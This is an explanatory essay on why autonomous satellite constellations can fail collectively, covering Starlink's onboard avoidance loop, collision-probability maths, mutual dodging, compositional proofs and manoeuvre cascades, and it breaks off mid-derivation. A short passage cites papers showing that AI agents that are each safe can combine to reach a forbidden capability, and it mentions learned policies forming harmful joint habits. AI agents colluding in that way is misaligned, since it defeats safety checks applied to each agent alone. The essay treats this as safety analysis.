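# Collective failures in constellations of autonomous spacecraft, and how to rule them out

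## How satellites avoid collisions and which decisions they make themselves

A satellite constellation is a group of satellites that one operator runs as a single system. Large constellations fly in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, where a satellite moves at nearly 8 km per second and circles the planet in about 90 minutes. About 16,000 working satellites were in orbit by mid-2026, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). *CAMmary* (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for designing avoidance manoeuvres, reports that ground sensors track roughly 35,000 objects larger than 10 cm. A collision at orbital speed leaves debris in the path of everything nearby, as happened in 2009 when the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 struck each other.

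An avoidance manoeuvre is a small engine burn that lowers the probability of a collision. At most operators, people still plan and approve each one. On Starlink, the largest constellation, software aboard each satellite handles most of the planning and approval, and thousands of satellites follow the same rules. Such a constellation can fail collectively even if every satellite follows its rules correctly: one manoeuvre may make others necessary, the satellites may use up a shared resource, or one fault may disable many of them. Ruling out such failures first requires knowing what each satellite decides, from what information, and how quickly.

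### Shells, conjunctions and screening

*Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022), a technical memo by SpaceX, describes the layout of the company's Starlink constellation. The satellites fill several orbital shells, each a set of orbits at about the same altitude and inclination (the tilt of the orbit relative to the equator). A shell has up to 72 orbital planes, and each plane holds several satellites in prescribed slots. In 2022 the shells lay between 500 and 600 km. SpaceX has since lowered its active satellites below 500 km, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti*, and the newest generation is to fly at about 350 km. The Starlink fleet, meaning all the satellites SpaceX runs under one set of decision rules, numbered more than 11,000 in October 2026. That is about two thirds of all active spacecraft in low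 Earth orbit, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches*.

Shells that house large constellations can be 50 times as dense with objects as neighbouring altitudes, according to a SpaceX note of October 2026 summarised in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the number of satellites in a shell roughly quadruples the number of pairs to watch, since *n* satellites form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

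Satellites drift and need regular burns to stay in position. SpaceX assigns each Starlink satellite a small station-keeping box, according to *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by NASA, SpaceX and two contractors. As the constellation matured, SpaceX tightened the boxes, and many satellites now make small corrections daily. A forecast of a satellite's position therefore goes out of date even when the satellite has no collision to avoid.

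A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Screening is the search for conjunctions by comparing one object's trajectory with those of all other known objects. For US operators, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a military unit, does this every eight hours. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) describes the procedure. The operator submits an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions and velocities that includes its planned manoeuvres. The squadron's software surrounds the satellite with an imaginary volume, moves that volume along the predicted path, usually for a week ahead, and looks for other objects whose own volumes cross it. Every crossing produces a conjunction data message (CDM), which gives the time of closest approach and each object's predicted position and velocity at that time.

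The CDM also includes each object's covariance, the stated uncertainty of its predicted position and velocity. The covariance can be pictured as an ellipsoid around the predicted position, small for a satellite that reports its own navigation fixes and large for a fragment that radar detects a few times a day. The US Commerce Department is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space, a civil counterpart to the military service. The system covered more than 11,345 satellites in August 2026, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026).

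### One conjunction from first prediction to closest approach

On 1 October 2025 the satellite STARLINK-32710 was due to pass about 9 km from another operator's satellite. The other satellite was manoeuvring, but its operator did not share an ephemeris, so screening relied on observation and could not include planned burns. At that distance, SpaceX put the probability of collision at zero. Tesla Mag gives the date and the Starlink satellite's name, and SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes what is evidently the same event with slightly rounder figures.

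Probability of collision, or Pc, is the estimated chance that a given conjunction ends in impact. The usual calculation treats both objects as spheres and adds their radii into one combined radius *R*. It then considers the plane perpendicular to their relative velocity, spreads the uncertainty of their relative position over that plane as a bell-shaped distribution, and asks how much of the distribution falls within a circle of radius *R*. Pavanello and colleagues list the assumptions behind it: the position errors of the two objects are independent and Gaussian, velocity errors do not matter, and the objects pass each other so fast that their relative path is straight. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with standard deviation σ at least ten times *R*, and the predicted miss distance is *d*, the integral reduces to

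Pc ≈ (*R*² / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²).

The table applies this formula to the distances in the STARLINK-32710 encounter. The combined radius of 10 m and the two values of σ are illustrative.

| Predicted miss distance | Pc if σ = 100 m | Pc if σ = 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 9 km | practically zero | practically zero |
| 57 m | 4 in 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1 km | practically zero | 3 in 100,000 |

The middle row shows the prediction after the other satellite fired its engine, four and a half hours before closest approach, and cut the expected distance from 9 km to 57 m. Most operators act when Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Newman and Hejduk. With good tracking, the Pc for a predicted pass at 57 m is forty times that threshold. With poor tracking, it falls below the threshold, as it would even for a predicted direct hit, because the same probability is spread over a much larger area. A low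 Pc can therefore mean either that the objects will miss each other or that their future positions are too uncertain to tell. For this reason, Newman and Hejduk warn that Pc alone is often not enough and that analysts should also weigh the geometry and the quality of the other object's orbit data.

SpaceX detected the burn within an hour using Stargaze, a system that observes passing objects with the star trackers on Starlink satellites (cameras that determine a satellite's orientation from the stars). Stargaze computed a new trajectory and issued fresh CDMs. Within another hour the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre, which restored the miss distance to about 1 km.

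### How a small burn moves a satellite by a kilometre

These burns are tiny, but they work because a slight change in speed alters how long each orbit takes, and the difference accumulates. A satellite that speeds up in its direction of travel climbs a little, and because a higher orbit takes longer, it reaches the crossing point late.

For a near-circular orbit the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the orbit's radius, *n* the angular rate at which the satellite goes round, and Δ*v* the change in speed. The burn changes the radius by

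Δ*a* = 2Δ*v* / *n*.

The SpaceX memo gives the relation between radius and angular rate, which for a small change is

Δ*n* = −(3*n* / 2*a*) × Δ*a* = −3Δ*v* / *a*.

After a time *t* the satellite is behind its old schedule by *a* × |Δ*n*| × *t*, that is,

along-track shift ≈ 3 × Δ*v* × *t*.

A burn of 1.2 cm per second, made twelve hours (43,200 seconds) ahead, shifts the satellite by 3 × 0.012 × 43,200 m, or about 1.5 km. At an altitude of 480 km, the same burn raises the orbit by only about 22 m, and the satellite reaches the crossing point a fifth of a second late. The rule describes the steady drift over several orbits. The satellite's position also swings once per orbit, here by no more than about 43 m, so the rule is unreliable for periods much shorter than an orbit. About seven tenths of the shift becomes miss distance when two orbits cross at right angles. Nearly none does when the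 satellites meet head-on, so the change in height has to provide the clearance.

A satellite that manoeuvres later therefore needs a larger change in velocity. Shifting its position by 1 km takes about 0.8 cm per second with twelve hours left, but about 3 cm per second with three hours left. In August 2026 another satellite, STARLINK-2140, received its updated warning only 30 minutes before closest approach, again after an unannounced manoeuvre. It was too late to fire its engine, so the satellite turned its body and solar panels edge-on to the approaching object. This made it a smaller target (reducing *R* in the formula) without changing its trajectory. Tesla Mag reports that the two satellites passed 134 m apart.

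### Starlink's onboard loop

When SpaceX started Starlink, no service could screen a trajectory within minutes. Hejduk and colleagues describe SpaceX's workaround, which is to request screening with a very large volume. The resulting CDMs cover many objects that pose no danger on the satellite's present path but might after a manoeuvre. The satellite stores these CDMs as a snapshot of the traffic around its orbit, and its onboard software can test a new trajectory against them without contacting the ground.

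The loop then runs as follows:

1. About every ten minutes the software recomputes the satellite's present position and its predicted path.
2. It looks 48 hours ahead and tests whether the satellite will stay within its station-keeping box, or, during a climb or descent, close enough to its assigned trajectory. If not, it plans one or more burns.
3. It compares the resulting path, with or without burns, with the stored CDMs. If any conjunction exceeds the risk threshold, it changes the path and tests again until it finds one that passes.
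4. It sends the new state and burn plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity, and the ground system turns them into an ephemeris for others to use.

The software's routine planner may change only burns that are more than 12 hours away, or more than three hours away if the satellite is climbing or descending. Within that period, only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change the plan. Satellites on station typically carry out a burn within about five hours of the plan becoming final, and climbing or descending satellites do so within about an hour.

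In control theory, this is a policy, a rule that turns the information a satellite holds into an action. Its parts are explicit (boxes, thresholds and time limits), and Hejduk and colleagues mention no learned component. They report that some burns cause a safety problem later than the 12 hours the software considers. In those cases, SpaceX accepts that the satellite will need a follow-on manoeuvre.

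The loop also depends on data from others. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites failed 22 times in the half-year to May 2026 to bring the risk down to target by manoeuvring. In 19 of these cases, the prediction for the other object was late, inconsistent or wrong. In the other three, the CDM did not arrive in time because of an outage at Space-Track.org, the website that distributes CDMs.

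### What "autonomous" means here

People in the industry usually call a satellite autonomous if it plans and executes its own manoeuvres on board. Hejduk and colleagues think it matters more whether the satellite's plans can reach other operators, and theirs can reach the satellite, before anyone acts on them. If a satellite has a nearly continuous link to the ground, information available in one place is available almost immediately in the other, so it makes little difference which computer does the calculation.

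In 2023, screening ran every eight hours and an operator could miss a cycle, so Newman and Hejduk put the necessary notice for a planned burn at 16 hours. A Starlink satellite on station could burn five hours after settling its plan. An operator who relied on the eight-hour cycle might therefore learn of the manoeuvre only after it had happened. The delay does little harm when the other object is debris, because debris doesn't manoeuvre. When it is an ordinary satellite, an agreement between operators can make up for the delay. NASA, for example, announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them, and SpaceX does all the dodging. Hejduk and colleagues considered the problem unsolvable under the arrangements of the time when two fleets both replan at short notice.

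SpaceX has since shortened its part of the delay. It now publishes new ephemerides every hour, which cover 72 hours and include covariance. Its own screening platform usually returns results in less than a minute, according to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*. This helps only if other operators take part. Starlink encountered roughly 650 manoeuvring satellites of other operators in 2026, and the operators shared ephemerides for only about half of them, Tesla Mag reports. Over six months SpaceX counted some 164,000 close approaches that came less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre. Most were presumably harmless, but if a manoeuvre had created a danger, the Starlink satellite would not have had the information to respond. Stargaze provides some of the missing information, but it does not track every catalogued object, according to Starlink's *Stargaze* page, and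 it can detect a burn only once the burn has begun.

Elsewhere, people make more of the decisions. At the European Space Agency (ESA), several teams typically start planning a manoeuvre when the Pc is above 1 in 10,000, according to Mediasat. The German Aerospace Center's overview, *Collision avoidance*, describes a process in which software does the screening, calculates the risk and designs the burn, while many operators leave the final go or no-go to analysts. NASA's Starling, a swarm of four small spacecraft, is closer to Starlink because NASA built it to plan and execute its own manoeuvres. Amazon says that it shares ephemerides and coordinates each launch of its Leo constellation with SpaceX, but this doesn't show how much its satellites decide for themselves.

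Researchers and operators disagree about whether software should have this authority at all. Pavanello and colleagues expect that, for the foreseeable future, a satellite's own computer could realistically only design the manoeuvre, not decide whether to carry it out. Starlink already goes further. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects on principle, arguing that Pc is an estimate that depends on a model, and that an automated chain that burns whenever Pc crosses a threshold treats the estimate as an authorisation. SpaceX's best reply is the case of STARLINK-32710, where waiting for human approval might have left too little time for a small burn to be enough. The two positions are partly compatible, since people can approve limits in advance and let software act within them.

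### How often satellites manoeuvre

Starlink satellites performed 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026. First-generation satellites performed 65,137 of them, a rate of about 36 per satellite per year, and second-generation satellites performed 142,015, a rate of about 46. The ten objects that caused the most manoeuvres were all satellites, mostly Chinese and Argentine, and one of them caused 1,809. In October 2026 SpaceX still cited about a thousand manoeuvres a day, which is roughly the same rate.

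SpaceX sets its threshold at a Pc of 3 in 10 million, compared with the customary 1 in 10,000, and adds criteria based on miss distance. The threshold is more than 300 times stricter, but with σ at 100 m, as in the illustration above, only about two and a half times as many encounters meet it. The customary rule then calls for action when the predicted miss is less than about 280 m, and SpaceX's when it is less than about 440 m. Poor tracking makes a far greater difference. With σ at 1 km, the customary rule never triggers, while SpaceX's triggers whenever the predicted miss is less than 3.2 km. Most of those burns avoid an object that would have missed anyway, which Sgobba calls "dodging ghosts".

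The rise in Starlink's manoeuvre counts does not measure crowding alone, because the counts also depend on the choice of threshold. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 manoeuvres for the half-year to November 2024 and 144,404 for the next. The following two half-years brought 148,696 and 207,152. Over the same period the fleet grew from about 6,000 satellites to more than 10,000, but SpaceX also tightened its threshold, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. Pavanello and colleagues cite an older figure of about 12 manoeuvres per satellite per year, which is for a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

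Each avoidance manoeuvre also leaves some risk of collision. Hugh Lewis, who studies space sustainability at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre reduces the probability of collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink may complete its millionth manoeuvre as early as June 2027. If each of a million manoeuvres left exactly that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. It would be 26% if each left a risk exactly at SpaceX's current threshold. Both figures are probably too high, because many manoeuvres leave a risk far below the threshold, as the one by STARLINK-32710 apparently did. But even very small risks could still add up to a significant one in a fleet that manoeuvres a thousand times a day.

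## Why satellites that each behave correctly can fail together

A satellite's software compares its planned path with the predicted paths of other objects, so it can guarantee avoiding a collision only if those objects keep to their announced paths. When one satellite manoeuvres to avoid a collision, it leaves its own announced path and breaks the assumption behind its neighbours' guarantees. Those guarantees don't hold again until the neighbours have received the new path with enough time to respond.

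Working satellites, unlike debris, manoeuvre daily, often for reasons unrelated to any conjunction. The unannounced burn that endangered STARLINK-32710 may have been correct under the other operator's rules. Oktenli notes that one fleet's manoeuvre can invalidate another's forecast and prompt a second manoeuvre, although this does not make a cascade inevitable. Forecasts can also fail without a burn. Hejduk and colleagues point out that a path may pass screening and become unsafe later, because space weather changes the predictions or because a satellite that cannot manoeuvre turns up on a new course.

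A proof that one satellite meets its specification therefore shows only that it does so under certain conditions. Proving that the constellation is safe also requires showing that all the satellites' conditions can hold at the same time.

### Two satellites that both step aside

Suppose two identical satellites, run by different operators, are each moving at 7.6 km per second on orbits that cross at right angles. Their published paths bring both to the crossing point at the same instant. Each satellite's software searches for a small burn that restores a safe distance, and both find the same one. A burn of 1.2 cm per second, made twelve hours ahead, makes a satellite arrive about 0.2 seconds late.

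Suppose first that only one of them delays, by a time τ. Let *v* be the speed and *t* the time since the punctual satellite passed the crossing point. The punctual satellite is then *v* × *t* beyond the crossing, and the late one is at *v* × (*t* − τ) on the other orbit. By Pythagoras, the square of their separation is *v*²[*t*² + (*t* − τ)²]. This is smallest halfway between the two arrivals, at *t* = τ/2, when the separation is *v*τ/√2. If the directions of travel differ by any angle θ, the same reasoning gives

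miss distance = *v* × τ × cos(θ/2).

For a right angle, this is 7.6 × 0.2 × 0.707, or about 1.1 km. The table lists the result for each combination of choices.

| | Second satellite keeps its path | Second satellite delays by 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| **First satellite keeps its path** | 0 km | 1.1 km |
| **First satellite delays by 0.2 s** | 1.1 km | 0 km |

Both satellites calculated correctly from the data they had. Each predicted a miss of 1.1 km, and would have achieved it if the other had stayed on its path. Because both were late by the same amount, they still met, 0.2 seconds later. Each burn also raised the satellite's orbit slightly, but this didn't help because both orbits rose equally. Both satellites could have moved safely if one had arrived 0.2 seconds early and the other 0.2 seconds late, in which case they would have missed by 2.1 km.

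The two delays can cause trouble even if they differ slightly, because τ in the formula is the difference between them. With a combined radius of 10 m and a position uncertainty of 100 m, as before, delays that differ by less than 0.08 seconds leave a miss distance below 440 m, where SpaceX's threshold requires action. The satellites collide only if their arrival times agree to within about 2 milliseconds, so two equal planned delays lead to a collision in only about 1 in 200 cases, which is still fifty times the customary threshold of 1 in 10,000.

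Two satellites that apply the same rule to matching data will select the same delay, however clever their software, so something has to tell them apart. At sea, a vessel gives way to another crossing from its right, so the same rule gives the two vessels different duties. Satellite operators have no formal equivalent. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) reports that operators often settle by email who will move. It cites a near miss in 2019 between the European satellite Aeolus and a Starlink satellite as an example of how fragile this arrangement is.

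Hejduk and colleagues point out that making one fleet responsible for all avoidance does not by itself remove the danger, because the other fleet may be planning a routine station-keeping burn for the same hours. They say that something very similar led to the collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because Cosmos 2251 was defunct and could not manoeuvre.

An abstract version of the problem appears in work on shields, which are filters that block unsafe actions of learning software. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) consider two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the joint choice of 1 and 1 is unsafe. A filter that allows an agent only those actions that are safe whatever the other does must confine both to 0, which rules out the better outcome in which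 exactly one chooses 1. The orbital crossing is harder because such a filter would block both of a satellite's options. Keeping the path is unsafe if the other satellite keeps its own, and delaying is unsafe if the other delays.

### When circular guarantees hold

Computer scientists met this difficulty decades ago in programs whose parts run at the same time. Their method, assume-guarantee reasoning, describes each part by an assumption *E* about its surroundings and a guarantee *M* that the part upholds as long as *E* is true. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, asked when such descriptions add up to a guarantee for the whole. Their Composition Principle has three conditions:

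1. If every part upholds its guarantee, the whole upholds the guarantee required of it.
2. If every part upholds its guarantee and the outside world behaves as assumed, every part's assumption is true.
3. Every part upholds its guarantee when its own assumption is true.

Under the principle, these premises imply that the whole upholds its guarantee whenever the outside world behaves as assumed. The reasoning is circular, as Abadi and Lamport acknowledge, because the guarantees and assumptions depend on each other. Whether this circularity is harmless depends on what the parts guarantee.

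In one example, two components are joined by wires. One never sends a "1" provided that it never receives a "2", and the other never sends a "2" provided that it never receives a "1". It follows that neither signal ever appears. The same reasoning fails for "eventually". If one component eventually sends a "1" provided that it eventually receives a "2", and the other does the reverse, it doesn't follow that both signals will appear. Each component can wait forever for the other and still satisfy its description. Two satellite operators would be in this position if each published a final plan only after seeing the other's.

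A requirement that something never happens is called a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happens is called a liveness property. Abadi and Lamport's main theorem allows guarantees to include liveness properties but requires every assumption to be a safety property.

Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, prove the principle for safety properties by induction on the length of a run. They consider the first step at which any guarantee fails. All guarantees held before that step, so all assumptions held too, and the part that acted in that step was still bound by its guarantee. That part could not have broken its guarantee, so there is no such step. The proof requires each guarantee to concern only one part, so that no other part's action can break it. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), later tightened the form of the guarantee.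 A plain "if *E*, then *M*" also allows a part to break its guarantee first if its surroundings break the assumption afterwards, so they required *M* to remain true at least one step longer than *E*.

Ordinary collision avoidance does not meet the second condition. Each satellite guarantees a safe distance, but its neighbour assumes that it will keep to its announced path, which it may have to leave to maintain that distance. Guaranteeing the announced path instead would satisfy the condition, but then no satellite could move to avoid a collision. A satellite also cannot guarantee a safe distance on its own, because either satellite in a pair can close the gap.

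Timing is another obstacle. In the formal model, one part acts at a time, and the others can consider the result before they act. In orbit, a comparable step lasts until everyone relying on a satellite's old path has received its new one. If satellites may burn before the next screening, two of them can easily act within the same step. A usable guarantee must therefore also govern when a satellite may change its path, for example by requiring it to announce the change and wait long enough for others to respond.

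### Safety as a property of the system

Accident investigators came to a similar view. Leveson (2016) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the usual methods of safety engineering, which concentrate on component failures, no longer suit software-intensive systems. Engineers count a component as failed only if it does not meet its requirements, so a component that meets a badly chosen requirement has not failed, however harmful the result.

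The main example in *Engineering a Safer World* is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification prescribed, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements. The book therefore classes the loss as a component interaction accident rather than a component failure accident, and concludes: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". The mutual delay of two satellites is also a component interaction accident, and more reliable thrusters would only make the delays match more closely.

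Organisations can fail this way too. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Separate groups had decided on the ship's design, the harbour ramp, the timetable and the crew's routines. Each group decided reasonably given what it knew, but none saw how the decisions would combine. Satellite operators who independently choose thresholds, planning horizons and station-keeping boxes are in a similar position.

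In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) calls for control over both the behaviour of individual components and their interactions. Her evidence consists of case histories, which show that accidents happen even when each component behaves correctly, but not how often to expect one in a given constellation.

Two recent papers on AI agents prove that safe parts do not always make a safe whole. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are safe on every input when alone but unsafe together. In the paper's terms, safety is therefore not compositional, meaning that it does not always carry over from the agents to the system they form. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a deliberately minimal counterexample to prove that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they have, even if neither can reach it alone. These counterexamples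 do not establish whether any particular system is unsafe.

### What a large fleet adds

Each satellite in a shell of *n* has *n* − 1 others to avoid, but the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows much faster. A hundred satellites form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 form just under 50 million. This count indicates how much there is to check, but it is a poor measure of danger because satellites in one fleet keep to prescribed slots, so most pairs never come close.

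The pairs matter more when several operators share a shell. If two fleets of 5,000 satellites share one, half of the 50 million pairs contain one satellite from each fleet. No single operator has written both sets of rules for those pairs or can test them together. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes how operators exchange conjunction reports on two objects at a time. But a burn that resolves one conjunction also changes the satellite's distance from every other neighbour, which can prompt further manoeuvres. Stability theory addresses whether such a chain of manoeuvres dies out.

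Small risks accumulate too, as the 63% chance of a collision in a million manoeuvres illustrates. That estimate uses the residual risk of one in a million that Hugh Lewis gives in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. If each of *N* manoeuvres leaves the same risk *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none ends in a collision is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one collision is therefore

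1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*).

A smaller residual risk reduces this chance almost in proportion once *Np* is well below one.

| Residual risk per manoeuvre | Expected collisions in a million manoeuvres | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

A collision risk that seems negligible for one satellite can be large across a fleet. A second-generation Starlink satellite manoeuvres about 46 times a year. If each manoeuvre left a one-in-a-million risk of collision, the satellite's chance of a collision would be about 1 in 22,000 a year, which hardly any operator would spend money to reduce. In a fleet of 10,000 such satellites, the chance of at least one collision would be 37% a year.

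The risk limit for each manoeuvre therefore has to come from a limit for the whole fleet. Lewis expects that Starlink may perform more than a million manoeuvres a year by 2030. At a million a year, an operator would need an average residual risk of about 1 in 100 million per manoeuvre to keep the annual chance of a collision below 1%. Many manoeuvres probably achieve that already. To place a fleet in the table, an assessor needs to know how many manoeuvres it performs and how residual risk varies across them.

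Independence is a strong assumption, because satellites that share software, tracking data and a model of the atmosphere also share errors. If each manoeuvre's risk stays the same, shared errors don't change the expected number of collisions, but they can make collisions happen together. In an extreme case, the million manoeuvres fall into 10,000 groups of 100, and a shared error makes either all or none of a group's manoeuvres end in collision. With a risk of one in a million per manoeuvre, the chance of any collision falls from 63% to 1%, but if one occurs, at least a hundred do. A lower chance of any collision can therefore come with a much greater possible loss.

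### When a specification for the individual is enough

In some arrangements, these examples would only show that the specifications were bad, and nobody would need to examine the constellation as a whole if each satellite's rules were good enough.

Lewis considers non-intersecting orbits the only safe way to manage several constellations. If each fleet has its own altitude band and its satellites stay inside that band even during avoidance manoeuvres, satellites from different fleets cannot collide, however they manoeuvre within it. This does not prevent conjunctions within a fleet, and satellites still cross other bands on their way up and down. Separation also uses up orbital space because, as Lewis notes, whoever occupies an altitude first keeps everyone else out.

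Ranking satellites by fixed priority prevents circular dependence, because each satellite relies only on those ranked above it. The agreement between NASA and SpaceX works this way, since NASA's spacecraft keep to their announced paths whatever SpaceX does. Hejduk and colleagues call the arrangement effective and workable, but doubt that one party could do all the dodging once several large autonomous fleets share the same orbits. In a longer ranking, the lowest satellite must avoid all the others, so someone has to show that it will always have a path left.

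In the example of Adalat and colleagues, one agent can safely choose 1 if the other promises always to choose 0. In the orbital crossing, one satellite can safely delay if the other promises to stay on its path, but if both keep a promise to stay, they collide. Promises therefore have to be compatible, and Adalat and colleagues certify the entire set at once. The agents can then safely rely on each other's promises because the proof covers all their permitted actions together.

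In simulations, good rules have also kept satellites apart without further messages. In *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints*, Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026) simulated 52 conjunctions between two manoeuvrable satellites, 200 times each. A planner worked out the rules for both satellites together beforehand. Even when the satellites exchanged no information after the initial warning, no run ended with a miss of less than 1 km. Communication mainly kept the satellites from moving more than they needed to. When they shared information continuously, 60% of runs ended in the desired range of 4 to 7 km, compared with 28% without communication. Simple rules that each operator applied alone also generally kept a safe distance, but did so by moving the satellites much further than necessary.

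This is evidence that individual rules can be enough for a pair, though the conditions were favourable. Each burn was 0.5 m per second, about forty times the burn in the crossing example. The initial miss distances ranged from 1 to 10 km, so the simulations did not include a predicted direct hit, where two burns that cancel each other do the most harm.

If a regulator published reference satellites and tested every new design against them instead of relying on joint planning, designs that passed might still fail together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In its simplest illustration, agents are points on a plane, and a group is compatible if no two points are more than a distance δ apart. Two points on opposite sides of a single reference point can each lie within δ of it, and so pass the test, yet violate the rule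 because they are 2δ from each other. Each satellite in the crossing example would likewise pass a test against a satellite that keeps its path.

They prove that passing the test guarantees compatibility only if there is a single largest compatible set that contains the references. Right-of-way rules illustrate how compatibility can fail otherwise. A fleet is consistent if all its satellites give way to traffic from the right, or if they all give way to traffic from the left. But when satellites from two such fleets with opposite rules meet at a crossing, either both give way or neither does. Li and colleagues find that adding references lets fewer designs pass the basic test but makes more designs safe alongside everything that does pass. For instance, publishing a reference satellite that gives way to traffic from the right would exclude designs that give way to traffic from the left.

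Separate altitude bands prevent collisions between fleets, so *Safety is Non-Compositional* goes too far, at least for satellites, when it concludes that better component design cannot stop components that each behave correctly from failing together. But this works only if no two fleets' bands overlap, and inspecting a single satellite cannot establish that.

### What has to be shown for the whole constellation

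A collision between two dodging satellites is only one way that satellites can fail together even though each behaves correctly. The table lists five claims that a constellation's safety case must support, along with the gap that single-satellite tests leave in the evidence for each. Testing a few satellites together narrows these gaps, but a claim about fleets of every size needs a separate proof.

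| Claim about the whole | How it can be false although every satellite passes its own test | What a demonstration must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre cascades die out | Each burn resolves the conjunction at hand but creates new ones for neighbours or for a later day | The amplification factor, meaning the number of further manoeuvres that one manoeuvre against an outside object sets off, stays small at the planned density of traffic |
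| Fleets do not dodge into each other | Each satellite clears the other's last announced path, and both then leave those paths | In every dangerous conjunction at least one side acts, and the combined manoeuvres leave a safe distance even if a message is late or lost |
| No member is starved | Every decision about a shared resource follows the rules, but the same satellite or task loses each time | Each member's waiting time and share of the burden have a known upper limit |
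| One fault cannot disable many satellites | All satellites pass the same test and contain the same undetected flaw | A common-cause failure, the loss of several satellites at once for one shared reason, can reach only a limited number before the operator stops it |
| Training has produced no harmful joint habits | A learned policy performs well alone but behaves badly among copies of itself or beside another fleet's policy | The policies stay within stated limits together, including in traffic that was absent from training |

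## Checking whether one manoeuvre sets off others

A satellite that dodges debris may come too close to a neighbour and start a cascade of manoeuvres. To show that such cascades die out, an assessor has to know how many further burns each burn causes and whether the disturbance shrinks or grows as it passes from satellite to satellite.

### How long a chain becomes

Suppose that each manoeuvre causes *R* others on average. A manoeuvre against an outside object then causes *R* further manoeuvres directly, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is less than 1, the expected number of further manoeuvres is

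*R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = *R* / (1 − *R*).

This is the average amplification factor. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the chain stops only when conditions change, for instance when no close neighbours remain. If *R* is below 1, it also equals the share of all manoeuvres that are follow-ons. At *R* = 0.8, each outside object leads to five manoeuvres on average, four of which are follow-ons.

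| *R* | Expected further manoeuvres | Chance of 20 or more in one chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |

The last column assumes that each manoeuvre causes either one other or none. Small changes in *R* matter most when it is near 1. For example, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the number of follow-on manoeuvres. A fleet could therefore seem stable for years and then need many more manoeuvres after a modest increase in traffic.

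### A model of the disturbance

The formula assumes that *R* stays the same along the chain, but it may change, because a satellite that makes a larger move than the one before it is more likely to disturb the next. Yimei Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University model this effect in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*. They treat the satellites of a shell like cars on a ring road, where one driver's tap on the brakes can grow into a jam further back. Each satellite responds only to the nearest one ahead. If the gap narrows, it climbs slightly to reduce its angular speed.

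Let *s*ᵢ be the difference between satellite *i*'s actual and planned gap to the satellite ahead, which is number *i* − 1. Let *w*ᵢ be the difference between its actual and planned angular speed. The gap changes at the rate

d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ₋₁ − *w*ᵢ.

For small disturbances, any policy of this kind reduces to

d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = α1 *s*ᵢ − α2 *w*ᵢ + α3 *w*ᵢ₋₁.

The sensitivity α1 describes how strongly a satellite responds to the gap, and α3 describes how strongly it responds to the relative speed. The satellite also responds to its own speed, and α2 is the sum of that response and α3. Chen and colleagues assume that α1 > 0 and α2 > α3 > 0.

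To see how a disturbance passes from one satellite to the next, suppose that the speeds vary as e^(λ*t*), so that differentiating them multiplies them by λ. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

λ² *w*ᵢ = α1(*w*ᵢ₋₁ − *w*ᵢ) − α2 λ *w*ᵢ + α3 λ *w*ᵢ₋₁.

Collecting terms gives *w*ᵢ = *H*(λ) × *w*ᵢ₋₁, with the transfer function

*H*(λ) = (α1 + α3 λ) / (λ² + α2 λ + α1).

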